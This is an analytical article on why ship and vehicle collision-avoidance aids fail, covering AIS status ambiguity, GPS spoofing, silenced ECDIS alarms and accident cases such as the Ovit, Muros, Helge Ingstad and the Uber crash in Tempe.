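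A count of switches also doesn't show how long each one lasts. A wrong identity may be harmless for two frames but could corrupt every prediction made from it if it lasts several seconds. *FC-Track* (2026) measures this duration. Its tracker made 308 switches, about as many as its rivals or slightly more, but corrected them sooner. Duration is probably more useful than the count to a person supervising such a system, because it determines whether there is time to act on the error.

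Trackers may also be able to warn of a switch before it happens. Some recent trackers carry a learned numerical summary of each object from frame to frame. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates* found that this summary changes more abruptly in the frames before a switch than during stable tracking. That result comes mainly from videos of dancers and athletes. The ARPA standards do not require a comparable signal.

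### The Uber crash in Tempe

A tracker can also cause harm by discarding the correct object's history. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away.

The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions and partly from its type. It expected a vehicle to follow its lane, for example, but had no expectations for an object it classed as "other", which it treated as stationary. Whenever the software changed its mind about the type, it stopped using the earlier positions to predict the path. It kept changing its mind about Herzberg:

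| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane or none |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time it predicted that she would enter the car's path, the car could no longer avoid her within the braking and steering limits the designers had set.

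The sensors had been detecting her for more than four seconds by then, and she had been walking across the road the whole time. A ship's plotter doesn't classify objects and just extends the line of their past positions, so it would probably have predicted the collision earlier.

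## What goes wrong when officers rely on what other ships transmit?

Every AIS report carries the sender's identity number, which seems to solve the problem of matching data to ships. But the officer then depends on whatever the other ship sends, and the display shows sensor readings and typed entries side by side.

### Sensor fields and typed fields

| AIS field | Source on the sending ship | What it describes |
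|---|---|---|
| Name and identity number | Entered when the set is installed | Which ship is transmitting |
| Position | Satellite receiver | Where the ship is |
| Course and speed over the ground | Satellite receiver | How the ship is moving over the seabed |
| Heading | Compass | Where the bow is pointing |
| Navigational status | Chosen from a list by the crew | What the crew last said the ship was doing |
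| Destination, arrival time, draught | Typed in by the crew | The voyage as someone last described it |

The typed fields can be ambiguous even when the crew fill them in honestly. According to the European proposal that IMO received in February 2026, nobody could be sure which time zone any reported arrival time used, and most ships gave a draught without its unit.

A ship's heading, course over the ground and status are three different facts. A ship crossing a current moves at an angle to its bow, and a drifting ship can move almost backwards. The status may not show which is happening, because the Collision Regulations count a vessel as "under way" whenever it is not at anchor, tied to the shore or aground. A ship drifting with its engine stopped is therefore under way, although many people would take the words to mean that it is going somewhere.

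### The ANL Wyong and the King Arthur

At 06:36 on 4 August 2018, the gas carrier King Arthur hit the container ship ANL Wyong four miles south-east of Gibraltar, in darkness and dense fog. Nobody was hurt, but the collision holed the ANL Wyong's port quarter and badly damaged the King Arthur's bow. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision* (2020) describes how a correct AIS symbol helped to cause the accident.

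The ANL Wyong had been stopped since 05:21. Its berth in Algeciras was occupied, and the pilots had told the crew to wait at least three miles outside the bay. The master left the bridge at 05:48, when there was little traffic nearby. The officer he left in charge was 26 and on his first contract as a certified watchkeeper.

The King Arthur was heading west at about 13 knots to meet a boat at 07:00, and its master was steering between slower ships. At 06:16 he turned to starboard to pass behind one of them, which brought him too close to another, and at 06:21 he began turning back to port. Then he noticed a new contact about 2.4 miles ahead. AIS identified it as the ANL Wyong and gave its status as "underway using engine", and its symbol pointed south-west. He concluded that the ship was crossing his bow from right to left.

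In fact its bow was pointing to 197° while the ship drifted at 2.2 knots towards 060°, 137 degrees away from its heading. A north-east-going current of about two knots accounts for most of that movement. Subtracting the current leaves roughly half a knot towards the east-south-east, which is about what a westerly wind might do to a loaded container ship.

The chief officer, at the King Arthur's other radar, had noted that the ANL Wyong would pass 0.3 miles away on the starboard side, but he did not tell the master. From 06:26 to 06:29 he was reporting to two shore stations by radio, and just before 06:34 the tanker Spread Eagle called to ask what the King Arthur intended to do. The caller said his ship was "right ahead of you", which could have described any of three ships on the radar. Less than a minute before the collision, the chief officer was still dealing with this call, assuring the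 Spread Eagle that the two ships would pass 0.6 miles apart.

During that conversation the master turned to starboard, from 275° to 300°, to pass behind the ANL Wyong. Turning to starboard brings a ship closer to one that would otherwise pass on its starboard side. If he turned two minutes before the closest approach, the ANL Wyong would have been 0.43 miles ahead and 0.3 miles to the right, about 35 degrees off the bow. The 25-degree turn would have left it only 10 degrees off the bow and reduced the CPA from 0.3 miles to 0.09, or about 170 metres, which is less than the ANL Wyong's length of 260 metres. These figures ignore the drift and the time the ship took to turn. When the master saw that the CPA was not increasing, he put the rudder hard to starboard, which turned his ship further towards the ANL Wyong.

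By then the master had evidently been watching the closest point of approach (CPA), which is usually given as a distance, without the side on which the other ship will pass. The chief officer knew the side, but MAIB thought the radio had distracted him and that he may also have been reluctant to challenge the master. He was on his first contract as chief officer, while the master had commanded the company's ships for 14 years.

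The AIS data were correct, although the status was literally correct but unhelpful. The master misread the other ship's symbol, mistaking its heading for its direction of travel. A short dashed line on the same symbol showed the ship's actual movement over the ground, which was almost backwards at two knots. A ship supposedly under power that moves this way is probably drifting.

MAIB criticised the watchkeepers on both ships for setting their radars to show AIS figures ahead of ARPA figures. One of its reasons was that AIS gives movement over the ground, when an officer needs movement through the water. This matters for judging which way a ship is heading, but it should not affect the CPA. If both ships are in the same current,

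(target's velocity through the water + current) − (own velocity through the water + current)

leaves the same relative velocity as before, because the current cancels. The chief officer's useful figure of 0.3 miles probably came from AIS, since the ship's data recorder shows that his display was set to it. The crew reported that the master's display was set to ARPA, but the recorder did not store that screen.

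A better symbol might not have prevented the collision. MAIB considered passing at 0.3 miles too close in fog and thought the King Arthur should have slowed down. On the ANL Wyong, the watchkeeper's radar showed three ships, including the King Arthur, due to pass inside his alarm limit of 0.4 miles. He sent a cadet to look out from the port side but did not call the master or start the engine, because he expected the others to keep clear. Nobody ashore warned either ship, and the traffic centre responsible for the area was not routinely using its collision alarm.

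Spain's investigators disagreed with parts of this account and did not approve the whole report, as MAIB acknowledged in its 2020 annual report. Its summary does not list the disputed points.

### One situation, three codes

At the time of the collision, 11 ships were waiting outside the bay to enter Algeciras or Gibraltar. Their crews had described the wait in three ways:

| AIS status | Ships |
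|---|---|
| Underway using engine | ANL Wyong, Xpress Vesuvio, MV Senorita, Kite Bay, CMA CGM Lapis, CIC Rolaco, Cherokee, BSL Piraeus |
| Not under command | MT Azra S, Ludwig Schulte |
| Restricted in ability to manoeuvre | Argentina |

The crew of the BSL Piraeus had also typed "Drift" after the port's name in the destination field. That was the only entry among the 11 that plainly described a ship waiting without using its engine.

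The two less common settings are for ships that most others must give way to in clear weather. "Not under command" is for a ship that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of an exceptional circumstance, such as an engine failure. "Restricted in ability to manoeuvre" is for a ship doing work such as laying cable. A crew merely waiting for a berth is not normally entitled to use either.

Some of the eight ships in the first row may have been moving under power at that moment, so the row does not prove that all eight crews had the same trouble as the ANL Wyong's. But an officer on another ship could not have told from the status which of them were moving. MAIB pointed out that the list of status settings had no entry for a ship under way but not making way, and that one of the 16 codes was unused. It recommended that Britain ask IMO to review the list, and the Maritime and Coastguard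 Agency planned to act by August 2021. The European proposal of 2026 does not change the status field.

### What AIS adds

These problems don't justify switching AIS off. MAIB called it a significant enhancement to a crew's awareness of their surroundings. On a crowded screen, the names it shows could have helped the King Arthur's chief officer tell which of the three ships ahead was the Spread Eagle. The European governments argue that knowing another ship's destination also helps a crew near a port decide whether to follow or overtake that ship, without using a busy radio channel.

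AIS also avoids some of ARPA's lag, because a ship that starts to turn can transmit its new heading within seconds. The radio signal can reach a receiver from behind a headland or through heavy rain, where radar may show nothing. A small fibreglass boat with a weak radar echo can still have a good transponder.

Not every vessel has to carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, because the international requirement covers only passenger ships and vessels above 300 gross tons. This is one reason to treat AIS as a supplement to radar and eyesight, as official guidance does.

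### False satellite positions

A ship's AIS position also depends on its satellite receiver, which can be jammed or spoofed. Jamming blocks out the satellite signals with noise, and the receiver usually loses its position. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver appears to work normally but calculates a false position. The ship's transponder then broadcasts this false position to everyone nearby, so an officer whose own receiver is working properly can still see the other ship shown in the wrong place.

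Late on 29 January 2026, some ships off California transmitted data that was obviously wrong. Seven ships approaching Long Beach reported GPS trouble to the traffic service, and AIS positions from at least seven vessels jumped. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that one container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. Another vessel's AIS stopped transmitting for nearly an hour. The US Coast Guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause. The night was clear, and all the ships reached port safely.

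Researchers can use such jumps to map the problem from AIS records. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from more than 367,000 vessels over about ten weeks from late November 2024. The researchers' software predicts each ship's next position from its earlier motion, much as a radar tracker does. It flags any report that is more than five kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots or puts the ship on land. The researchers counted an episode only when at least 70% of a ship's reports in half an hour were flagged. They then looked for places where many ships had episodes at once, since a faulty transponder would affect only one ship. They found 31 hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

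This is good evidence that spoofing is widespread, but the method detects only large errors. None of the three tests would detect a false position that stays within a few hundred metres of the true one or moves away from it gradually, as the Royal Majesty's did at only half a knot. Either error could still put a ship on a shoal.

The Royal Institute of Navigation, a British professional body, asked mariners about their own experience. Shipping Telegraph reports that 212 of the 271 respondents had met interference. They most often named these systems as affected:

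| System | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | 85% |
| AIS | 75% |
| ECDIS | 70% |
| Radar | 51% |

About a quarter of respondents were not confident that their systems could easily detect spoofing. Most respondents worked on tankers, and people who have had trouble may be more likely to answer such a survey, so these percentages do not describe the world fleet.

Half the respondents named radar, possibly because many radar screens show AIS symbols and many take own ship's speed from a satellite receiver, as the P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci's did. Interference can corrupt the symbols and the speed, but not the radar echoes, which need no satellite, or ARPA's CPA.

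### Did interference cause the accidents of 2025?

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground on the Eliza Shoals, near Jeddah in the Red Sea, and stayed there for more than five weeks. Its AIS positions had been jumping beforehand, and Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) notes that one of them was some 80 kilometres inland. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of spoofing at the same place in January 2025.

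It is less certain that the interference caused the grounding. A captain at the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that false signals had given the crew inaccurate positions, and Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reported this as confirmation. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* is more cautious, and the shipowners' association BIMCO writes that the ship "allegedly" grounded after spoofing. Tracking data show what the ship transmitted, but not which position the officers were steering by or whether anyone compared it with the radar. A jump of 80 kilometres should have been hard to miss, so if spoofing caused the grounding, either the error was subtler at the critical time or the crew had no other position they trusted. Spoofing is the most likely cause, but proving it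 would require evidence from the bridge.

The link is much weaker for the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn, which collided in the Gulf of Oman just after midnight on 17 June 2025, during the fighting between Iran and Israel. The tracking service TankerTrackers, quoted by Invezz (2025), reported that the Front Eagle was heading south at 13.1 knots when it turned to starboard and hit the Adalynn's port quarter. The Adalynn was heading south-east at 4.8 knots.

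Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* states that interference was active in the area at the time. *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision*, an article by the maritime intelligence company Windward, describes persistent jamming before the collision and presents the case as a sign of a new threat. Lloyd's List dates the interference with the Front Eagle's AIS to 15 June, more than 24 hours before the ships collided.

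TankerTrackers saw no sign that interference was responsible. The Front Eagle's owner, Frontline, called the collision a navigational incident, and the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates attributed it to a misjudgement by one of the ships, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). The ministry was relying on preliminary information, and Frontline and Windward, which sells ship-tracking services, both had an interest in the answer. The public reconstruction of the turn also comes from AIS, the system whose reliability is in question. Interference nearby is established, but its role in the collision is only suspected. Even with no satellite signal, both crews could have used radar and looked for each other's lights.

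### Count sensors, not screens

The Royal Academy of Engineering (2011) warned that many systems people expect to be independent all rely on GPS, so one failure could disable them together. A ship's bridge has the same weakness, because the electronic chart, the ship's own AIS transmission and the AIS symbols on the radar can all depend on satellite positions.

Suppose a false signal shifts the reported position of every ship in an area one mile to the east. Every position has the same error, so the error cancels when one is subtracted from another. AIS symbols still sit on top of their radar echoes, and AIS and ARPA still give the same CPA, yet the ship is a mile from where the chart shows it. The officer can see the mismatch only by comparing the position with something fixed, such as the coastline on radar or the depth under the keel. Admiralty (2025), the UKHO's brand for charts and guidance,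 recommends both checks. Real spoofing is often cruder and may put many ships at nearly the same spot, which radar would expose at once.

The value of agreement can be worked out. Bayes' rule gives

new odds that the position is false = old odds × (chance of agreement if it is false / chance of agreement if it is true)

Suppose an officer in certain waters thinks there is a 10% chance that the satellite position is false. A radar fix on a headland would agree with a true position 95% of the time and with a false one 5% of the time. If the fix agrees, the chance that the position is false drops to about 0.6%. A second screen fed by the same satellite receiver would agree whether the position is true or false, so its agreement leaves the chance at 10%.

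Whether two sources are independent depends on the error. A second satellite receiver on a ship helps if the first one's antenna cable breaks, but it offers little protection against spoofing, which can affect both. On the Royal Majesty, two dead-reckoning positions agreed for more than a day because they were calculated from the same compass and log. Dead reckoning may not be fully independent of satellites either, since mariners in the Royal Institute of Navigation's survey listed gyrocompasses and Doppler logs among the equipment affected by interference.

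Officers using a fused display should therefore count the independent sensors that measured a fact, rather than the screens or symbols that show it. When radar and AIS data are merged into one symbol, two sensors measure the other ship's relative position, but only that ship's compass measures its heading, and no sensor measures its status.

The King Arthur's master had a symbol showing the ANL Wyong pointing south-west and a status of "underway using engine", which seemed to support each other. The symbol's direction came from a compass and the status from a menu, so neither measured movement. The ANL Wyong's satellite receiver and the King Arthur's own radar did, and either could have shown him that the ANL Wyong was barely moving.

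## Why did electronic chart warnings fail to prevent groundings?

ECDIS compares the ship's position with charted depths, so unlike a paper chart it can warn the crew before the ship reaches shallow water. But the warning depends on settings an officer chooses, and someone has to notice it. Several ships have run aground on charted banks while ECDIS was working and showing the right position. Their crews had planned routes straight across the banks, and no warning alerted them to the danger.

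### The settings behind the warnings

The most important setting is the safety contour, the crew's chosen limit of safe water. The managers of the tanker Ovit gave their officers a formula for it, which appears in MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014):

safety contour = 1.5 × (draught + squat)

Draught is how deep the hull reaches, and squat is how much further a moving ship sinks in shallow water. The Ovit's draught was 7.9 metres and its squat was 1 metre, so the formula gave 1.5 × (7.9 + 1), or 13.35 metres. Admiralty (2026) lists the usual depth lines on charts as 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 metres, so ECDIS rounds the figure up to 20. All the water between 13.35 and 20 metres deep then looks unsafe, although the ship could cross it.

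Officers can also allow for the tide. In Admiralty's example, a ship that needs 8.2 metres of water can use a charted depth of 4.7 metres, rounded up to 5, when the tide adds 3.5 metres. The officer then has to change the setting as the tide falls.

The default safety contour of 30 metres is too deep for most ships, so the alarm sounds early and often. A ship approaching a bank crosses the deeper contour first, so Admiralty's guide is wrong to say that too deep a contour makes the alarm sound too late.

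The look-ahead zone, or guard zone, is a wedge of water in front of the ship. The officer sets its angle and how many minutes ahead it reaches, and the contour alarm should sound when the wedge touches the safety contour. At 12 knots, a wedge set to 50 degrees and five minutes reaches one mile ahead. At 15 minutes, it is three miles long and about two and a half miles wide at the far end. The longer setting gives more notice, but in a narrow channel the wedge would touch shallow water nearly all the time.

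ECDIS can also check a route before the ship sails. It scans the planned line and a strip on either side, and lists the hazards it finds. The officer sets the width of the strip, called the cross-track distance. During the voyage, an alarm sounds if the ship strays further than this from the line, but the alarm is useful only if the line itself is safe.

The IMO requires alarms for five conditions: crossing the safety contour, leaving the route, losing the position signal, approaching a critical point such as a waypoint, and a mismatch between the coordinate systems of the chart and the receiver. When these ships grounded, the standard required only an "indication", which could be silent, for a route planned across the safety contour.

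### The Ovit: a warning nobody could hear

On 18 September 2013 the Ovit was carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Italy. The third officer, on his first contract as an officer, had planned a route that crossed the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait. He had checked the route by scrolling along it on the screen, and neither the master nor the chief officer checked it again. The chief officer was on watch, in good visibility, and was keeping the ship close to the planned route.

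| Time | Available warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 04:09 | Lights of the buoys marking the bank, five miles off | The cadet on lookout saw flashing lights but did not report them |
| 04:11 | Alarm at Dover Coastguard | A trainee cancelled it |
| 04:17 | Ship crosses the 30-metre contour | The contour alarm was almost certainly disabled |
| 04:27 | Ship passes over a charted depth of 13 metres | ECDIS showed a grounding alert without sound |
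| 04:34 | Ship stops on the bank | The chief officer thought the engines had failed |
| 04:53 | Chief officer zooms in on the chart | He realised the ship was aground |

The times for the buoys and the grounding alert come from MAIB's simulator reconstruction. The safety contour was set to the default 30 metres, and the ship had already crossed it harmlessly at 02:51. The cross-track distance was set to zero, so the off-route alarm was active whenever the ship was even slightly off its planned route. The grounding alert therefore appeared beside an alarm that was nearly always active.

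The "display and highlight dangers" option was set to "never", which disabled the compulsory contour alarm. The ECDIS had no working connection to its loudspeaker, possibly since its installation in 2011, and the officers had not reported this. They had also turned off the function that loads the best chart, and the screen showed a 1:350,000 chart although a 1:45,000 chart was on board. Nobody had set a depth alarm on the echo sounder, much as the Royal Majesty's crew had left theirs at zero.

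After the accident, investigators showed the officers the route-check page for their voyage. The page had a warning at the top that the route was unsafe and the words "no alarms" at the bottom. The officers took "no alarms" to mean that the route had no hazards, but it referred to data from the ship's sensors. All of them had taken a course on this model of ECDIS. The master told investigators he had been embarrassed to ask questions in front of junior officers.

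The coastguard's alarm worked, but both qualified officers on duty were on a meal break, leaving an unqualified trainee unsupervised. The trainee, who was talking to a different ship by radio, chose "authorise", which cancelled the alarm entirely. Choosing "acknowledge" would have stopped the sound but left the ship's symbol flashing, and the alarm would have sounded again when the ship itself entered the warning zone.

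### The Muros: one warning among 3,000

On the Muros, the warning did reach an officer's screen. Just before midnight on 2 December 2016, the master told the second officer, who was taking over the watch, to change to a shorter route down England's east coast. She dragged several waypoints west with the mouse. The new route crossed Haisborough Sand, where the water was too shallow for the ship's draught of just over six metres.

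ECDIS checked the route automatically when the officer saved it. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017), the check produced more than 3,000 warnings, including the risk of grounding on the sand. It covered the whole voyage from berth to berth, and she closed the list, assuming that the hazards were mostly near the ports, where a pilot would be on board. Reading the list at five seconds a warning would have taken over four hours, and the ship ran aground less than two and a half hours after turning onto the new route. But the officer had changed only a few legs, and she knew she could check legs individually.

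She relied on looking at the chart instead. Further south, the new line seemed to run close to another shoal, Cross Sand, on a small-scale chart. She zoomed in, and a more detailed chart showed that the line was more than a mile clear. When the line also looked close to Haisborough Sand, she assumed it would be clear by a similar distance and did not zoom in, but this time the danger was real.

The ship crossed the ten-metre contour half an hour before grounding, but no alarm sounded. Someone had disabled the sounder through software that normally only service engineers use. The guard zone was off, and the option to highlight dangers was set to "never", as on the Ovit, which had the same make of ECDIS. Changing these settings required a password that the officers reportedly didn't know. The crew considered the lack of alarms a benefit.

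The system had another fault that the officers could hardly have guessed. In simulations, MAIB found that this model gave the contour alarm only if the "safety depth", a separate setting that highlights individual soundings, was at least as deep as the safety contour. On the Muros, the safety depth was 7 metres and the safety contour was 8.5 metres, so switching the guard zone back on would not have restored the alarm. The manual did warn against setting the safety depth shallower than the safety contour.

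MAIB thought the second officer's alertness was low at that hour and that she might have dozed. An audible alarm is most useful when an officer is drowsy or asleep.

Another cargo ship, the CFL Performer, had grounded on the same sandbank in 2008, also after an officer changed the route on ECDIS. Its guard zone was not set either. None of its officers had ECDIS training, but the officers of the Muros had taken a general course and one on their own model. A lack of training therefore cannot explain both groundings.

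### The Kaami: a check nobody ran

The cargo ship Kaami ran aground on a shoal off the west coast of Scotland on 23 March 2020. A helicopter rescued the crew, but the ship was a total loss. gCaptain's *MAIB report reveals holes in cargo ship's voyage planning process before grounding* explains that the master relied on his experience of the strait. Nobody calculated how much water the ship needed under the keel, so the safety contour on the electronic chart was wrong, and nobody ran the route check.

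The accident report, MAIB (2021), includes a figure of a safety check on a single leg, which shows 15 errors. An officer could have read those in a minute or two. The Muros's 3,000 warnings covered a whole voyage and came from another make of ECDIS, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest that checking leg by leg is practical.

The danger was also visible during the passage. The Press and Journal's *Investigators say missed warnings led to Kaami running aground* quotes the report's finding that the officer's screen showed both the safety contour and a danger symbol at the shoal. The alerts were not selected, and the buzzers were silenced. A louder buzzer might not have prevented the grounding, since MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) reports that the crew did not recognise the hazard even after a local fishing boat gave them a spoken warning.

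### Why most alarms are false

Even when the equipment is accurate, most alarms about rare dangers sound when there is no danger. For example, the Ovit did cross the 30-metre line at 02:51, but the water there was more than deep enough for it.

Suppose a ship meets 1,000 situations that ECDIS has to judge, and two of them are dangerous. The alarm detects both dangers but also sounds in a certain share of the harmless situations. The proportion of alarms that are real is

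real dangers / (real dangers + harmless situations × false-alarm rate)

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 2 | 50% |

In the first row, the system detects every danger and correctly classifies 95% of harmless situations, yet 25 of every 26 alarms are false. An officer who checks the first ten alarms will probably find no danger and may reasonably expect none from the next. Since detection can't improve, the proportion of false alarms would fall only if the system had a lower false-alarm rate or if a higher share of situations were dangerous.

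These figures explain why officers stop checking, but they don't justify stopping. At a minute each, checking all 52 alarms would take less than an hour and might prevent two groundings. But most alarms come near ports and in narrow channels, where officers have the least time to check them.

Staff on shore have reacted in the same way. The traffic centre responsible for the waters where the ANL Wyong and the King Arthur collided kept its automatic collision alarm off because dense traffic set it off constantly. Such an alarm has to compare pairs of ships, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of ships. The 11 ships waiting outside the bay that morning made 55 pairs, and 22 ships would have made 231.

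### What officers do with the alarms

British and Danish accident investigators studied how crews use ECDIS in ordinary service because a series of groundings had shown that crews were not using it as its designers intended. For MAIB and DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021), they interviewed 155 users and sailed on 31 ships of various types in European waters between February and July 2018. The interviews are better evidence of officers' reasons than accident reports, but they do not measure how common each practice is across the world fleet.

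The full study, MAIB and DMAIB's *ECDIS Application and Usability*, found that the most common annoyance was the number of alerts. Officers dealt with them in several ways:

- They left alarm settings such as the guard zone unset.
- They muted the sound or, where the software did not allow this, physically disabled the sounder.
- They accepted each alert without investigating it.
- They ignored or bypassed the route check and looked over the route by eye.

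Their main reason was distraction, particularly with a pilot on board, when everyone was already watching the buoys and the channel. Officers who tried to use the route check said they could easily miss a critical warning among the trivial ones. The study quotes a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners in which 45% of all respondents, and 60% of third officers, agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them.

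The investigators found it harder to understand why crews disabled alarms on coastal and open-sea passages, where alarms are fewer and a lone officer may not be looking at the screen. One likely explanation is that crews kept the settings they had made in port. Some officers said they avoided changing settings because they feared they couldn't restore them.

Settings could also be hard to find because makers gave them different names. A third officer on a ferry searched the manual for "guard zone" without success because that maker called it "lookahead". Other makers' names for it include "safety frame" and "searchlight". Some officers who planned voyages did not know the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth, the distinction that mattered on the Muros.

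Most users nevertheless liked ECDIS, mainly because it shows the ship's position continuously. The study describes officers who distrusted the alerts but had "unfounded confidence in the reliability of information displayed". Experience could explain both attitudes, because the displayed position is nearly always right and the alarms are nearly always irrelevant. An officer can therefore rely too much on one part of a system and too little on another.

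The study also lists 15 groundings between 2008 and 2017 in which the setup or use of ECDIS played a part. In seven of them the audible alarm was muted, disabled or broken, and in an eighth it was either not set or failed to sound. Investigators chose these cases because ECDIS had contributed, and we don't know how many ships sail safely with their alarms off, so we can't calculate how much silencing them raises the risk.

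### Misuse or bad design?

The argument for blaming the crew is strongest for the Ovit. The company had given them the right formula, the better chart was on board, and the buoys were visible for 25 minutes. Anyone who checked the planned route on a suitable chart would have seen the bank without an alarm. On all three ships, the master either planned the unsafe route or failed to check it.

Crews on very different ships silenced the same alarms, and blaming the crews doesn't explain why. On the ferry Commodore Clipper, which struck a charted rock off Guernsey in 2014, company policy allowed the crew to disable the sound, after masters across the fleet complained that constant alarms distracted them. The visual alarms stayed on, but the crew ignored the one for leaving the route.

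Some makers had already avoided the faults found on the Muros. MAIB tested four other approved models. Some did not let users switch off the guard zone, and some did not accept a safety depth shallower than the safety contour. The rules therefore allowed a safer design but did not require it.

Even perfect settings would not have prevented every grounding. On the bulk carrier Universal Durban, the automatic route check failed to identify the danger. On an Australian patrol vessel, the look-ahead zone probably missed a reef because the chart marked it as a single point, although the reef was much larger.

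MAIB changed its emphasis over these years. In 2014 its chief inspector called the Ovit officers' knowledge "wholly inadequate", though he also criticised systems that let users disable key safety features. By 2017 it thought the widespread disabling of alarms pointed to wider problems with design. The joint study found deep-rooted flaws in how the shipping industry introduces new technology.

On this evidence, poor planning and supervision put the ships on unsafe routes, which officers could have prevented with ordinary care. The silent alarms were mainly a design problem, because the systems produced more warnings than the bridge crew could check and made the important ones easy to miss. Silencing the alarms can leave a ship less safe than it would be with paper charts, because a paper chart always shows its printed depths, whereas ECDIS can hide them when the officer zooms out or selects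 a simpler display.

Some of the design has improved. A revised chart display standard, compulsory on existing ships from September 2017, reduced the number of hazards that trigger a sound. Alarms and warnings now sound, but cautions appear silently in yellow (Admiralty's guide to alerts, 2026). Newer charts have depth lines every metre or half metre in some areas, which would let a ship like the Ovit set a contour close to 13.35 metres. Gridded depth data should eventually allow ECDIS to draw the line at any depth, but only on ships with equipment built to IMO's latest standard.

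Officers' knowledge has apparently not caught up. Admiralty cites an assessment by the insurer NorthStandard in which half the crew members struggled to tell high-priority alarms from general alerts, and NorthStandard's finding that more than two-thirds of bridge teams did not know how to set the safety contour correctly. Admiralty has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells guides on the subject, but they agree with what the investigators heard in 2018. The Kaami ran aground two and a half years after the quieter alarms became compulsory, and its crew could not hear those either because the buzzers were set to zero.

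## Why did crews keep to a wrong picture when the display was right?

The crew of the Kaami did not recognise the shoal ahead even after a fishing boat had warned them about it. In a Norwegian fjord in 2018, a frigate's watchkeeper answered a radio warning but refused to turn, because the turn seemed to lead towards a platform, which was actually the ship giving the warning.

### The Helge Ingstad and the Sola TS

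At 04:01 on 8 November 2018 the frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the loaded oil tanker Sola TS outside the Sture oil terminal, north of Bergen. The night was clear. Seven of the 137 people on the frigate had minor injuries, and the frigate later sank. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) reconstructs what each person on the bridge believed.

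The frigate was heading south at about 17 knots. According to Offshore Energy's *Helge Ingstad's Crew Members Were Unaware Sola TS Was a Moving Object*, the tanker was still alongside, with its deck well lit, when the terminal first came into view. Anyone on the frigate who took the lights for part of the terminal was therefore right at first. That belief became false gradually, because the tanker began leaving the quay at 03:36 and had reached only 3.2 knots by 03:52.

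Between 03:45 and 03:53, one officer handed over the watch to another. At the radar, they discussed whether the lights came from a quay, a fish farm or a platform, all plausible in that fjord. They told investigators that the object had an AIS signal but no speed vector. This was consistent with a fixed object, since installations can also carry AIS transponders. The outgoing officer had selected one of two AIS signals and read the name "Sola TS". The incoming officer remembered only a blue mark, which seemed to belong to a fixed installation.

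The crew did not set the radar to track the object because they thought it was stationary. Without tracking, no collision alarm could sound for it, and the crew lost one of the best checks on their belief. If they had started tracking at 03:53, the radar should have had steady figures by about 03:56, five minutes before the collision.

Even two range readings would have helped. In the 100 seconds after 03:57:27, the distance between the ships fell by 1,210 metres, whereas the distance to a fixed object would have fallen by about 870 metres at the frigate's speed.

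| Time | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 03:57:27 | 2,720 m | The tanker's pilot has seen the frigate but cannot identify it |
| 03:59:07 | 1,510 m | The tanker's crew flash a signal lamp; the frigate then turns slightly to port |
| 03:59:57 | 875 m | The pilot calls the frigate by name |
| 04:00:27 | 500 m | The frigate's officer offers to turn to starboard after passing "the platform" |
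| 04:00:47 | 250 m | At about this time, the officer realises that the lights are moving |
| 04:01:15 | 0 m | The ships collide |

The frigate was receiving AIS signals but not transmitting its own, so the pilot had to ask the traffic centre on shore for the frigate's name. The operator there had logged the frigate's arrival in the area but had not plotted its movements. Getting the name took 104 of the last 192 seconds before the collision.

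The pilot then told the frigate to turn to starboard immediately. The officer thought the call came from one of three northbound ships that the frigate was tracking on the other side, and that its crew wanted more room. A turn to starboard would have taken the frigate closer to the "platform", so the officer refused. The pilot had given the tanker's name in the call, but the officer evidently did not connect it with the lights.

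One of the seven people on watch, the helmsman, understood that the lights belonged to a vessel. The helmsman, who took over the wheel at 03:48, assumed that the lookout had reported it and that the officers could see it on AIS. The port lookout had looked through binoculars, seen no navigation lights and concluded that the lights were on a quay. The tanker's crew had left nine deck lights on while they secured equipment, and the glare hid both the navigation lights and the signal lamp. The starboard lookout was away eating until two minutes before the collision.

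### The Fitzgerald and the ACX Crystal

At 01:30 on 17 June 2017 the US destroyer Fitzgerald and the container ship ACX Crystal collided off Japan in good visibility. Seven sailors on the destroyer drowned. The Collision Regulations required the destroyer to give way because the container ship was on its starboard side.

The destroyer's crew were supposed to build two separate pictures of the traffic. On the bridge, the officer of the deck (the US Navy's term for the watchkeeper) used a radar set to a range of 12 miles. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Marine Accident Investigation Report* (2019) found that this radar was poorly adjusted, which left clutter (unwanted echoes) on its screen out to two or three miles from the ship.

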